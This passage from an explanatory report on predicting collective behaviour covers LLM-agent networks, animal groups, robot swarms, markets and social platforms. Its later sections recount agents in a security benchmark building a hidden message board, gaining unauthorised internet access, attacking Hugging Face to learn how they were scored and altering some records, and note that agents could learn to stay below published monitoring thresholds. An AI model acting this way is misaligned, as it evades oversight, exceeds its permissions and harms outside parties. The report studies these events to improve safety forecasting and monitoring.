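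A monitor that compares only neighbours would miss this kind of disagreement, but the order parameter for the whole group would show it. In 36 of the 90 runs where local agreement was almost equally strong everywhere, the group had no common answer.

### Where a group ends up and how fast it gets there

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, argues that a designer's choice of network hardly affects the result. Dhayalkar measured how agents running on eight small open models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing one other agent's confidence in it, then used these measurements in place of the models to simulate 10,000 agents on small-world, random and hub networks. After 30 rounds, algebraic connectivity and the average number of contacts explained almost none of the variation in the group's average confidence.

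Dhayalkar's result is weaker evidence against network theory than it seems, because it concerns what a group agrees on, while algebraic connectivity in the averaging model predicts only how fast the group agrees. For the same reason, it is compatible with the finding by Passaro and colleagues that networks often change the speed of agreement but seldom change which option wins. Similarly, in real groups of 12 agents, changing the network (including to small-world wiring) moved a model's final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

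The measurements do undermine the averaging model in another way. An agent's new estimate was often higher or lower than both its own earlier estimate and the one it had just heard, and an average of the two can't fall outside that range. These shifts accumulated, and groups running on four of the eight models came to believe false claims on every type of network. Rephrasing the messages could also move the final average by as much as 85 points in an otherwise identical run.

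Committed agents had much less influence here than in the naming game. When 10% of agents always held that a claim was true with 95% confidence, the group's average confidence moved by at most 15 points. One plausible reason is that agents in the naming game earn points for matching their partners, while these agents gain nothing by agreeing. The committed agents did make groups reach agreement less often, and Llama's groups went from agreeing in every run to agreeing in none. But Dhayalkar counted a group as agreeing only if the standard deviation of its members' confidence was below 12 points. If that calculation included the committed agents, their own answers may explain part of the drop, because a group with 10% of its agents at 95% confidence and the rest at 50% already has a standard deviation of 13.5 points.

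How agents respond can reverse the usual ranking of networks. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, placed 100 Gemini 1.5 Flash agents on ten networks and asked them a yes-or-no question about green energy. When 80 agents started on "yes" and 20 on "no", a lattice in which agents knew only their neighbours always reached agreement, in fewer than five rounds on average, while the fully connected group never did in ten runs. When the majority started on "no" instead, every network agreed within about five rounds.

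The agents' measured responses may explain this. On this kind of question, half of them switched from "yes" to "no" when about 55% of their peers disagreed, but switching from "no" to "yes" took about 95%. In the fully connected group, each agent on "no" sees 81% of the others on "yes", which is rarely enough to change its mind. If agents instead have 19 random contacts each, about 8% of them will by chance see at most one "no". Those on "no" are then likely to switch, which makes it easier for others to follow. A forecaster who assumed that more links always help would have chosen the fully connected network, where every agent sees the same majority and few are persuaded by it. However, each network was run only ten times, so even if all ten runs failed, the true chance of agreement could be as high as about 26%.

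## Tests on animals and robots

Researchers have experimented on groups of language-model agents for only a few years, so they have had little time to check whether a successful forecast was right for the right reason. Biologists have been filming flocks, schools and swarms for much longer, and in one well-known case they found that a model had reproduced a group's behaviour using the wrong rule.

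### Marching locusts

Young desert locusts cannot fly, but they march together in large bands. In 2006 Buhl and colleagues put some in a ring-shaped arena, at densities from 2 to 62 moving locusts per square metre. They reported that the locusts marched in a common direction at high densities but not at low ones. Flocking models such as Vicsek's predict this change. In these models, each animal tries to match its neighbours' directions but makes errors, which average out once it has enough neighbours.

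*The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) points out that density and order usually rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them a locust responds to. The researchers separated the two with virtual reality. A real locust walked freely in the middle of a projected band, whose density (1 to 64 locusts per square metre) and order (from random directions to identical ones) they set independently. In 421 trials covering 64 combinations, the real locust's alignment with the band depended strongly on order but not detectably on density. It aligned even with a very sparse band if the band's members all marched the same way. When the researchers reanalysed the 2006 data, allowing for the statistical effects of group size, they again found no effect of density.

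Sayin and colleagues also tested whether locusts copy their neighbours' directions. They placed 50 locusts, one at a time, between two virtual bands that marched side by side in the same direction. A locust that copies directions would march parallel to the bands. Instead, the locusts mostly headed straight for one band or the other, at right angles to the march. The researchers conclude that locusts pursue their neighbours and do not explicitly align with them. A locust that follows a neighbour moving away from it ends up going the same way, so a band of pursuers can march in order without copying each other's directions.

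In their alternative model, a ring of brain cells represents all the directions around the locust, and each neighbour excites a patch of cells for the direction in which it lies. If two neighbours are close together, their patches merge and the locust heads between them. If they are far apart, the patches compete until only one remains, and the locust heads towards that neighbour. Eleven locusts that followed a pair of virtual ones behaved this way, switching from the middle to one side as the gap widened. Simulated groups that used the rule also marched in order.

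The rule depends on sight. In Kenya, researchers released 367 marked locusts into wild bands. Some of the marked locusts had clipped antennae or painted eyes, but only those with fully covered eyes failed to move in the band's direction.

Virtual locusts do not react to the real one, so the density experiment measured how one animal responds to an existing band. It could not show whether a sparse group of real locusts would start to march. The evidence against copying is stronger, because the two rules predicted different directions and the locusts moved in the one that copying would not produce.

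Both rules predict that a dense, undisturbed band of locusts will keep marching, but their predictions could differ if spraying killed three-quarters of the band. If order depends on density, the survivors may fall below the tipping point and scatter, whereas if locusts respond to order, the survivors may well keep marching. A model with the wrong mechanism can therefore forecast the behaviour of groups like those already recorded but fail when someone intervenes, which is often when a safety forecast is needed.

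### Alignment without an alignment rule

More detailed recordings do not always solve this problem. Salahshour (2026), in *Bearing, heading and the perceptual geometry of collective motion*, shows that tracking data can seem to reveal an alignment rule where none exists. Salahshour, who also worked on the locust study, considers an animal that steers only towards its neighbour's position but perceives that position with a short delay. The animal is then always heading for where its neighbour used to be. Averaged over all the directions in which the neighbour might lie, this produces an apparent tendency to align, with a strength proportional to

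−(1/d) × slope of [d × K(d)]

where d is the distance to the neighbour and K(d) is the strength of the attraction at that distance. If the attraction fades as e^(−d/ξ), then d × K(d) rises until d reaches ξ and falls after that. The animal therefore seems to turn away from its neighbour's direction of travel at distances below ξ and to copy it at greater distances. In simulated pairs with ξ set to 2, the change came at 1.95.

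Most tracking studies make the confusion worse because they infer the direction an animal faces from its movement. Salahshour therefore used recordings of fish and pigeons in which other researchers had measured body orientation separately. Neighbours' orientation helped explain how the fish turned when the turns were calculated one way, but not when they were calculated another way. The result for the pigeons was unclear. Simulations with known rules showed that neither result could establish whether the animals align directly.

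### Starlings and startled fish

Two different rules can also produce the same behaviour until something disturbs the group. Most flocking models assume that a bird responds to every neighbour within a fixed distance. Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007). They photographed ten flocking events over Rome's main railway station, with up to 2,600 starlings in a flock, and reconstructed the birds' positions in three dimensions.

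A starling's nearest neighbour is rarely directly ahead or behind. This pattern weakens with each more distant neighbour, and Ballerini and colleagues took the point where it disappears as the limit of a bird's interactions. The limit was six or seven birds in both dense and sparse flocks. That corresponds to about 1.3 metres in the densest flock, where the nearest neighbour was 0.68 metres away on average, and 2.8 metres in the sparsest, where it was 1.51 metres away. If the limit were a fixed distance, it would include about 11 times as many birds in the densest flock as in the sparsest.

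Either rule can hold a simulated flock together when nothing disturbs it. When Ballerini and colleagues simulated a predator's attack, flocks that used a fixed distance most often broke into five groups, while those that used a fixed number of neighbours most often stayed whole. Under the fixed-distance rule, a bird that drifts out of range stops responding to the others, but under the fixed-number rule it still follows its nearest neighbours. The simulation had only two dimensions and the researchers did not compare it with measurements of real attacks, so it supports the fixed-number rule but does not show how accurate the rule's forecasts are.

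The starlings' rule does not apply to every species. In *Revealing the hidden networks of interaction in mobile animal groups*, Rosenthal, Twomey and colleagues (2015) note that neither a fixed distance nor a fixed number of neighbours describes well what golden shiners, a small schooling fish, respond to. The researchers used what each fish could see to work out which fish influenced which others.

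They filmed schools of about 150 fish and analysed 138 occasions when one fish startled for no apparent reason. If they had dropped something into the water, many fish could have reacted to the splash instead of to one another. For each event, they reconstructed every fish's field of view and looked for what best predicted which fish would respond first. The result was

P(response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

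h = 0.302 − 1.421 × (log of distance) − 0.126 × rank

The rank is 1 if the startled fish looks largest to the observer, 2 if it looks second largest, and so on. Each step down in rank lowers the odds of a response by about 12%, and ten steps lower them by about 72%. The researchers used these probabilities to build a network in which every link has a weight and a direction. They could calculate this network using data from just before a startle.

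Startles spread further when the neighbours of the first fish to startle had strong links to one another, which suggests a complex contagion. In simulations on the recorded networks, a rule based on the share of visible neighbours that had startled matched the data better than rules based on the number of startled neighbours or on a single contact. The same rule also explained why fish near the front and sides had the most influence. Fish there see fewer others, so one startled neighbour is a larger share of those they see.

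Rosenthal and colleagues fitted the response formula only to the first fish to react, so its success in matching the size of whole cascades is a partial test. But they fitted the relation between clustering and cascade size to the same 138 events, and they report its strength rather than its error on held-out events. The method also forecasts a cascade only after a fish has startled. Each fish startled about once every 3.3 hours, and the method doesn't predict which will startle next.

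The forecast assumes that the network stays fixed while the startle spreads. *On the integration of collective motion and temporal synchrony in animal collectives* describes this as reasonable when behaviour spreads much faster than links change. The alarm spread through the shiners at about twice the top speed of any fish.

### Robots that build shapes and drones that flock

Engineers write their robots' rules, so they don't have to infer them. But they still have to test whether real robots follow those rules closely enough for the group to behave as planned.

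In 2014, engineers at Harvard University gave 1,024 small robots called Kilobots a picture of a shape and had them arrange themselves into it. Each robot moved on vibrating legs and could sense only the distance to others within 10 centimetres. The engineers had a proof that the method would always produce the shape if the robots behaved ideally. The full swarm formed two shapes in about 12 hours each, and smaller groups succeeded in all 11 further experiments. About 100 robots formed the same rectangle ten times but packed themselves into it differently each time. The engineers could therefore forecast the final shape, but not where each robot would end up.

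The real swarm also behaved in ways that idealised models had not predicted. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots, and moving robots knocked stationary ones out of place. Rare faults matter more in a large group. If each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a run, the chance of at least one breakdown is about 1% with ten robots and 64% with 1,024. The engineers found that rare faults could stop the whole process, so they programmed the robots to detect one another's failures. Even with this protection, two successful runs at full size are weak evidence that the swarm is reliable.

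In *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018) tuned a flocking rule with 11 adjustable settings in a simulator that included wind, sensor errors and a one-second communication delay. A search program tried 15,000 combinations of settings for each flight speed, scoring each in a ten-minute simulation of 100 drones. The best combinations scored 0.92, 0.87 and 0.80 out of 1 at speeds of 4, 6 and 8 metres per second. When the researchers simulated each of these combinations 100 more times, the average scores fell to 0.81, 0.78 and 0.73, and the drones occasionally collided. Some drop is normal, because the highest of thousands of noisy scores is probably partly due to luck.

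A few collisions also lowered the score only slightly, so the search favoured dense flocks, which were better coordinated but less safe. Before flying real drones, Vásárhelyi and colleagues increased the repulsion between them by hand and changed several other settings.

Thirty drones then flew for 10 to 15 minutes at a time without colliding. Their nearest neighbours were 12 to 30 metres away on average, and the closest approaches were about 5 to 15 metres. Each drone's position was uncertain by 2 to 3 metres, so the smallest gaps could have been much narrower than measured. The flights show that the design can work, but they are a weaker test of the simulator's accuracy because the settings and the number of drones had changed and the researchers chose the published flights to illustrate typical patterns.

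### The gap between simulated and real behaviour

The difference between simulated and real performance, which robotics researchers call the *reality gap*, tends to affect some kinds of forecast more than others. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) used simulations to map which settings produce which group behaviours, then tried selected settings on wheeled robots. Most behaviours reappeared, but milling, in which the robots circle a common centre, was stable over a narrower range of settings than in the simulation. The type of behaviour was therefore easier to forecast than the range of settings that would produce it.

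Differences in ordinary software can cause part of the gap between simulated and real robots. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), robots learned group behaviours from demonstrations in simulation. The behaviours were still recognisable on real robots, except that one group trained to spread out gathered together instead. Scores changed partly because the real robots had a built-in protection layer that the simulator lacked, and this layer happened to improve performance on one task. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that missing safety checks or a different control rate can cause unexpected behaviour. One remedy is to run the same control code in simulation and on the robots, as the simulator *Pogosim* (2025) does for small swarm robots.

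*Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2025) uses another approach, in which researchers measure the real robots, put the measurements into the simulator, test the swarm there and then deploy it. They correct the simulator or the robots whenever the simulated and real behaviour differ. This should improve later forecasts, but the runs used for the corrections no longer count as held-out tests.

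Robots can also test models of animal behaviour by joining the group. In *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026), a robot under a tank used a magnet to move a plastic guppy among real fish. The researchers trained a separate control program against each of several simulated models of fish behaviour, then compared how many goals each program reached per trial in simulation and with real fish. They measured the gap by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the results would have to shift, in goals per trial, to match.

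When a program was tested with the same simulated fish it had trained with, the gap was at most 1.22. With a different fish model, the gap was between 7.90 and 47.54, so the choice of model mattered far more than chance differences between runs. The test could therefore rank the models, but even the best left a substantial gap with real fish. The test would be hard for a model that only reproduces old recordings, because the robot's actions create situations that the recordings may not contain.

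### Checking every possible run

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability of an outcome from a mathematical model that covers all the ways a swarm can behave, whereas simulations and flight tests sample only some of them. The user supplies the possible states, the probability of moving from each state to every other, and a property to check, such as "with a probability of at least 99%, every robot stops within nine steps".

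Suppose one of three robots has received a command to stop. At each step, every robot that has the command sends it to one that doesn't, and each transmission succeeds half the time. The state is the number of robots with the command. From state 1, the swarm moves to state 2 with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays. From state 2, both informed robots try to reach the last one, so the swarm moves to state 3 with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Following these probabilities forward gives

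| Steps | One robot has the command | Two have it | All three have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 98.8% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% |

The property holds for nine steps but not for eight. The calculation also covers events too rare to test. After 20 steps, the chance that some robot still lacks the command is about 3 in a million, and confirming this would take about a million simulated runs without a failure. If some choices have no known probability, such as which robot an attacker will jam, a model checker can calculate the worst case over all the possible choices.

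The guarantee applies to the model, which may differ from the real swarm. If transmissions succeed only 40% of the time, the probability of stopping all three robots within nine steps falls from 99.4% to 97.3%, and the property no longer holds. The user has to measure inputs such as the transmission success rate on real robots, and any fault left out of the model has a calculated probability of zero.

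The other limit is the number of states. If each robot can be in ten states, three robots have 1,000 combined states, ten have 10 billion, and 100 have 10^100. When the robots are interchangeable, it is enough to count the robots in each state, which reduces the total for ten robots to 92,378. In 2012 Savas Konur, Clare Dixon and Michael Fisher used model checking to analyse a swarm of robots that search for food. Counting still leaves about 4.3 trillion combinations for 100 robots, and it discards information about which robots are near one another. Some tools sample runs of the model instead, but rare events are then hard to detect again.

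### Which lessons apply to language-model agents

The locust experiment would be easy to repeat with language models, because a developer can write the messages an agent sees and separately vary the number of peers, how much they agree and what they argue. Baumann and Starnini did part of this when they measured responses to every combination of sharing and non-sharing contacts. Unlike a locust, a language model might recognise an artificial situation and respond to it as a test.

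The animals' particular rules are unlikely to transfer to language-model agents. A starling tracks six or seven neighbours, but the software around an agent determines how many messages it reads. A shiner either startles or doesn't, and its contacts barely change in the fraction of a second in which a startle spreads. An agent that receives an alarming message can rewrite it, ignore it, or contact an agent it has never dealt with before.

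Software agents have a close equivalent of the reality gap, since they may behave differently in deployment than in tests because a tool returns an error, a permission check blocks an action or messages arrive late. Running the same code in both removes some of these differences, but it cannot reproduce outside services or customers' requests.

The Kilobots' method of checking one another may work less well for language models. Robots' motors tend to fail separately. If three monitors each miss 10% of faults independently, all three miss only 0.1% of faults. But three copies of one language model may miss the same kinds of faults, and in the worst case all three miss the same 10%.

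Model checking could not cover the agents themselves. Even in the naming game, where each agent has only 1,365 possible memories, a group of 24 has more than 10^51 combinations when the agents are treated as interchangeable. The software that connects the agents can be much simpler. A developer could model its rules for passing on a stop command or granting permissions, assume that agents may make any decision, including the worst, and check whether any sequence of decisions circumvents the rules. The result would hold however the agents behave, as long as they can act only through the channels in the model.

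## Evidence from markets, social platforms and deployed AI agents

Agents in a live system may find channels that its developer did not model, and nobody can rerun events from the same starting state to see what else might have happened. Researchers usually explain collective behaviour in markets, on social platforms and among deployed AI agents after the event. Judging how predictable that behaviour was requires separating these explanations from forecasts made beforehand.

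### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then quickly recovered. Many of the traders were programs reacting to one another's orders. Twelve days later, staff of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a preliminary report. According to Compliance Week, the staff found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, and listed six working hypotheses.

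The CFTC and SEC gave their main explanation in September 2010, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises it, a trader used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge a holding of shares. The algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

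This rule can create a feedback loop. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast trading programs then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000, even though no buyer has appeared who will hold the contracts. The regulators reported that high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, and that prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

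Others emphasised different causes. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues reported in 2017 that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. In 2019 Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen blamed a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line. US authorities had already charged a trader in London, arguing that the trader's fake sell orders had contributed to the crash. These causes could have acted together, and records of a single crash are not enough to measure how much each one mattered.

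The closest thing to a warning sign was VPIN, a measure of the imbalance between buying and selling. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara reported after the crash that VPIN had been unusually high beforehand. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later recalculated it and found that it had peaked only after the crash.

Agent-based models have since reproduced flash crashes in several ways. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) bases its simulated traders on the behaviour Kirilenko and colleagues observed in real traders on 6 May. Such a model can show that this behaviour is enough to cause a crash, but it is not a held-out test, because the behaviour comes from the day of the crash. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), crashes occur when high-frequency traders widen the gap between buying and selling prices and then sell at the same time. *Herding and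 Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) models crises that involve borrowed money and prices only weakly tied to underlying value. Since different mechanisms can produce similar crashes, reproducing a crash does not identify its cause.

These models are more useful when they make testable predictions. In the *Rock around the Clock* model, crashes become more frequent but shorter when high-frequency traders cancel more of their orders. Restricting cancellations should therefore make crashes less frequent but longer, which a regulator could test by comparing markets with and without the restriction.

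### Predicting how far a post will spread

Posts on social platforms are a better test than market crashes because there are far more of them. Martin and colleagues used 852 million tweets from February 2015 to predict how often other users would retweet a link, using only information available before it was posted. They fitted their models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. The table shows the share of the variation in retweets that the models explained.

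| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Content and topic | Close to 0 |
| Content, topic and the link's past success | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | Almost 0.2 |
| The above plus the user's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

The average number of retweets on a user's last 200 tweets predicted almost as well as all the information combined. Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variation is chance, although they cannot rule out that better data would help. In their simulations of cascades on a network of 7 million users, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could sometimes do much better than 0.48, but even small errors in estimating a post's appeal greatly reduced accuracy.

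Stronger evidence that chance matters comes from an experiment, described in *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), in which people chose songs in several separate online "worlds". The worlds started under identical conditions but ended with very different song rankings. The experiment is the human equivalent of restarting a group of software agents from the same state.

Much of the later work uses "peeking", where the forecaster watches a post's early spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) had already proposed a fair way to score such forecasts. Once a post reaches a certain number of shares, the forecaster predicts whether it will reach the typical final size of posts that got that far. About half do, so a forecaster can't score well by predicting that every post will stay small.

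*Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025) measures how much early engagement data improves predictions of which posts will go viral. Only 4.73% of the posts it studied did. Its main score is roughly the share of flagged posts that go viral, averaged over different thresholds for flagging, so random guessing scores about 0.05. Models that used only content scored about 0.13, while a model that also used the first 30 minutes of engagement scored 0.43. The second model's AUC was 0.92, but AUC doesn't show how many of the posts it flags would be false alarms when viral posts are rare.

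Seeing more of a news story's early spread does not always make it easier to predict how widely it will be shared. In *From Veracity to Diffusion* (2025), the AUC for identifying the most widely shared 5% of real news stories rose from 0.69 after one tweet to 0.91 after ten. For fake stories it fell from 0.66 to 0.54, little better than guessing. A monitor tuned on real news could therefore miss the fake stories that will spread most widely.

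Newer methods combine more kinds of information. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses a post's text, images, user data and early spread, and outperforms earlier methods on two datasets. But it also forecasts only after the post has begun to spread, so its results cannot be compared with the 0.48 that Martin and colleagues achieved with forecasts made beforehand.

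Baumann and Starnini could forecast cascades among language-model agents before the cascades started because they had measured how the agents responded to every relevant situation. On a live platform, researchers cannot ask each user the same question 200 times, and every post competes for attention with whatever else appears that day.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a site where AI agents post, comment and vote in topic forums. It lets researchers observe a large population of agents outside the laboratory. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents, but the number that interact may be much smaller. Passaro and colleagues refer to hundreds of thousands of agents in communities with a steep hierarchy.

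*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers Moltbook's first 3.5 days. As on human platforms, a few participants were far more active than the rest, and agents were on average only 2.91 links apart. But the agents wrote a great deal about their own identity and used phrases such as "my human" that have no parallel on ordinary social media. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compares the network with human ones and finds differences in structure.

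Because of this inequality, a forecast based on an average agent would be unreliable. In the first days, participation followed a power law with an exponent of 1.70, so agents ten times as active were only about one-fiftieth as common. When the exponent is below 2, the average depends heavily on the few most active agents and keeps changing as larger samples bring in more extreme ones. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) studies a related weakness by testing how well the network holds together when parts of it are lost.

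It is also unclear how much of the activity is autonomous. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes a site with no human users, whereas *Structural Divergence* describes one where humans and agents both take part. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) states only that agents "may operate autonomously", and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* acknowledges that some posts could come from humans or simple bots. Researchers cannot settle this from the text alone, because a person can tell an agent what to post and the language model will still write the words. They would also need the owners' instructions.

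If people steer many of the agents, the site's behaviour may follow human fashions, which a laboratory copy containing only the models would not reproduce. A few steered agents could also act as an undetected committed minority.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The best-documented case of unplanned collective behaviour among AI agents began in a test that was supposed to keep the agents apart. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents that were stuck on their tasks set up an improvised message board, shared discoveries, divided up work and adopted goals from one another. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

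The roughly 1,200 agents on the board were among tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files between them. The roughly 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark was scored. They already had a way to produce correct answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to take part.

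Neither OpenAI nor METR mentions any forecast or group-level measure that existed before the attack. But there had been warning signs:

- **12 May:** an agent left the first known message for others during a training run.
- **Late May:** an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and gaining internet access they were not supposed to have.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage, but the people leading it did not know about the board. Their repairs happened to erase it.
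- **8 July:** agents set up a new board.
- **10–13 July:** agents attacked Hugging Face.
- **19 July:** a security alert led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

The simplest baseline, which assumes that nothing changes, would have done well here. Anyone who knew that agents had built a board in May and June could have predicted that they would build another when similar tests resumed. That forecast would not have included their attack on an outside company, but it would have been a reason to watch them closely.

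OpenAI found only in a later review that unauthorised communication had increased over a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is weaker evidence than a test on a new incident, because OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate and used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitoring in its review.

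### Explaining who joined and when

Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, built a model of the incident after the event. In a mean-field game, each agent chooses what is best for itself given the average behaviour of the others. Here an agent attacks only if

π > η / (η + ψ + c)

where π is its belief that the scorer checks how it got its answer, and η is how risky it thinks an attack is. The other two terms measure how far the evidence can be altered by the agent alone (ψ) or by the group (c). With η = 0.5, ψ = 1 and c = 0, only agents with a belief above 33% attack. If a publicly shared discovery raises ψ to 3, the threshold falls to 14%, and every agent with a belief between the two values now has a reason to join.

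Agents responding to the same news can produce a sudden rush like this, which looks like contagion even if they aren't copying one another. One version of Graber's model, in which agents don't directly influence one another, matched five of six features of the real participation record. This is a weak test because that version has five adjustable parameters and takes the times of six discoveries from the same record.

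Graber also tried to make the model produce the discoveries itself, but the timing was wrong. About a dozen agents had made the actual breakthroughs, and some of them were directing many others. A mean-field model averages over all agents, so it loses the influence of these few. Even a forecaster who understood the typical agent perfectly could therefore have failed to predict when the attack would start.

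Once the attack was under way, it was easy to predict whether newcomers would join. Of the 163 agents that first read the board after the main discoveries, 142 joined, half of those within about 18 minutes of arriving. A forecast that every newcomer would join would have been right 87% of the time but would have left little time to intervene.

### When agents and connections change

A forecast for a live system can fail because someone changes the agents. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. A rate measured in one set-up may therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same model.

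Developers can partly address this by rerunning tests after each update. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a matching version that lacked only the suspected cause. Agents running on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% without the cause. A developer can rerun the whole set on a new model for between $0.54 and $47, which tests whether the explanations of past incidents also predict the new model's behaviour. But the rates do not measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, because every test recreates a situation chosen for its reported harm.

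Connections between agents can change even faster than models. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and all the central coordinators that METR identified had finished their runs by the morning of 12 July. A map of which agents were directing which on 10 July would have been out of date two days later.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

People can also change a system by reacting to a forecast about it. Suppose a forecaster publishes a prediction that a share p of drivers will take a certain road, and the share that actually takes it is

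f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p

If the forecast is 90%, only 45% take the road. Only a forecast of 60% remains correct after publication, because f(0.6) = 0.6. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, chiefly that people's response changes continuously with the forecast. Finding it requires knowing f, which researchers cannot estimate from past data if nobody published forecasts before.

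Some systems have several self-consistent forecasts, each of which would come true if announced. For example, a bank's depositors might all withdraw their money if a forecaster predicts that more than half of them will, and otherwise all leave it there. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would then both be correct, and the forecaster's choice between them would decide whether the bank fails.

AI agents can respond to published information too. In July, the agents got their mistaken belief about the scorer from the ExploitGym paper. If a developer published the level of communication that triggers an alarm, agents or attackers might learn to stay just below it.

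It is also hard to score a warning that someone acts on. If an operator shuts down a swarm because a model predicts an attack, nobody learns whether the attack would have happened. Developers could run swarms in a sealed test environment and let a random share of the flagged ones continue, to measure how often the predicted attacks happen.

### Attackers and incomplete records

Past failure rates are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because attackers look for weak points, such as a network's hubs. However, Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of 72 reported incidents in which AI agents caused real-world harm. In those 62, agents typically did what their task required but missed a hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

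Even after an event, investigators may not know exactly what happened. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's count with an earlier belief that only one or two agents had been involved. METR estimates that its transcripts contain just over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. The investigators had to reconstruct when individual actions occurred, and agents had altered some of the records in about 7% of the transcripts.

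Even these small gaps in the data could hide the start of a cascade if only a few agents made the crucial discoveries. The main set of transcripts also included only agents that had used the board. It can show what those agents did next, but not how likely an agent was to find the board, because that requires data on agents that never found it.

Because there was so much text, METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had been running on the same model. The investigators caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.
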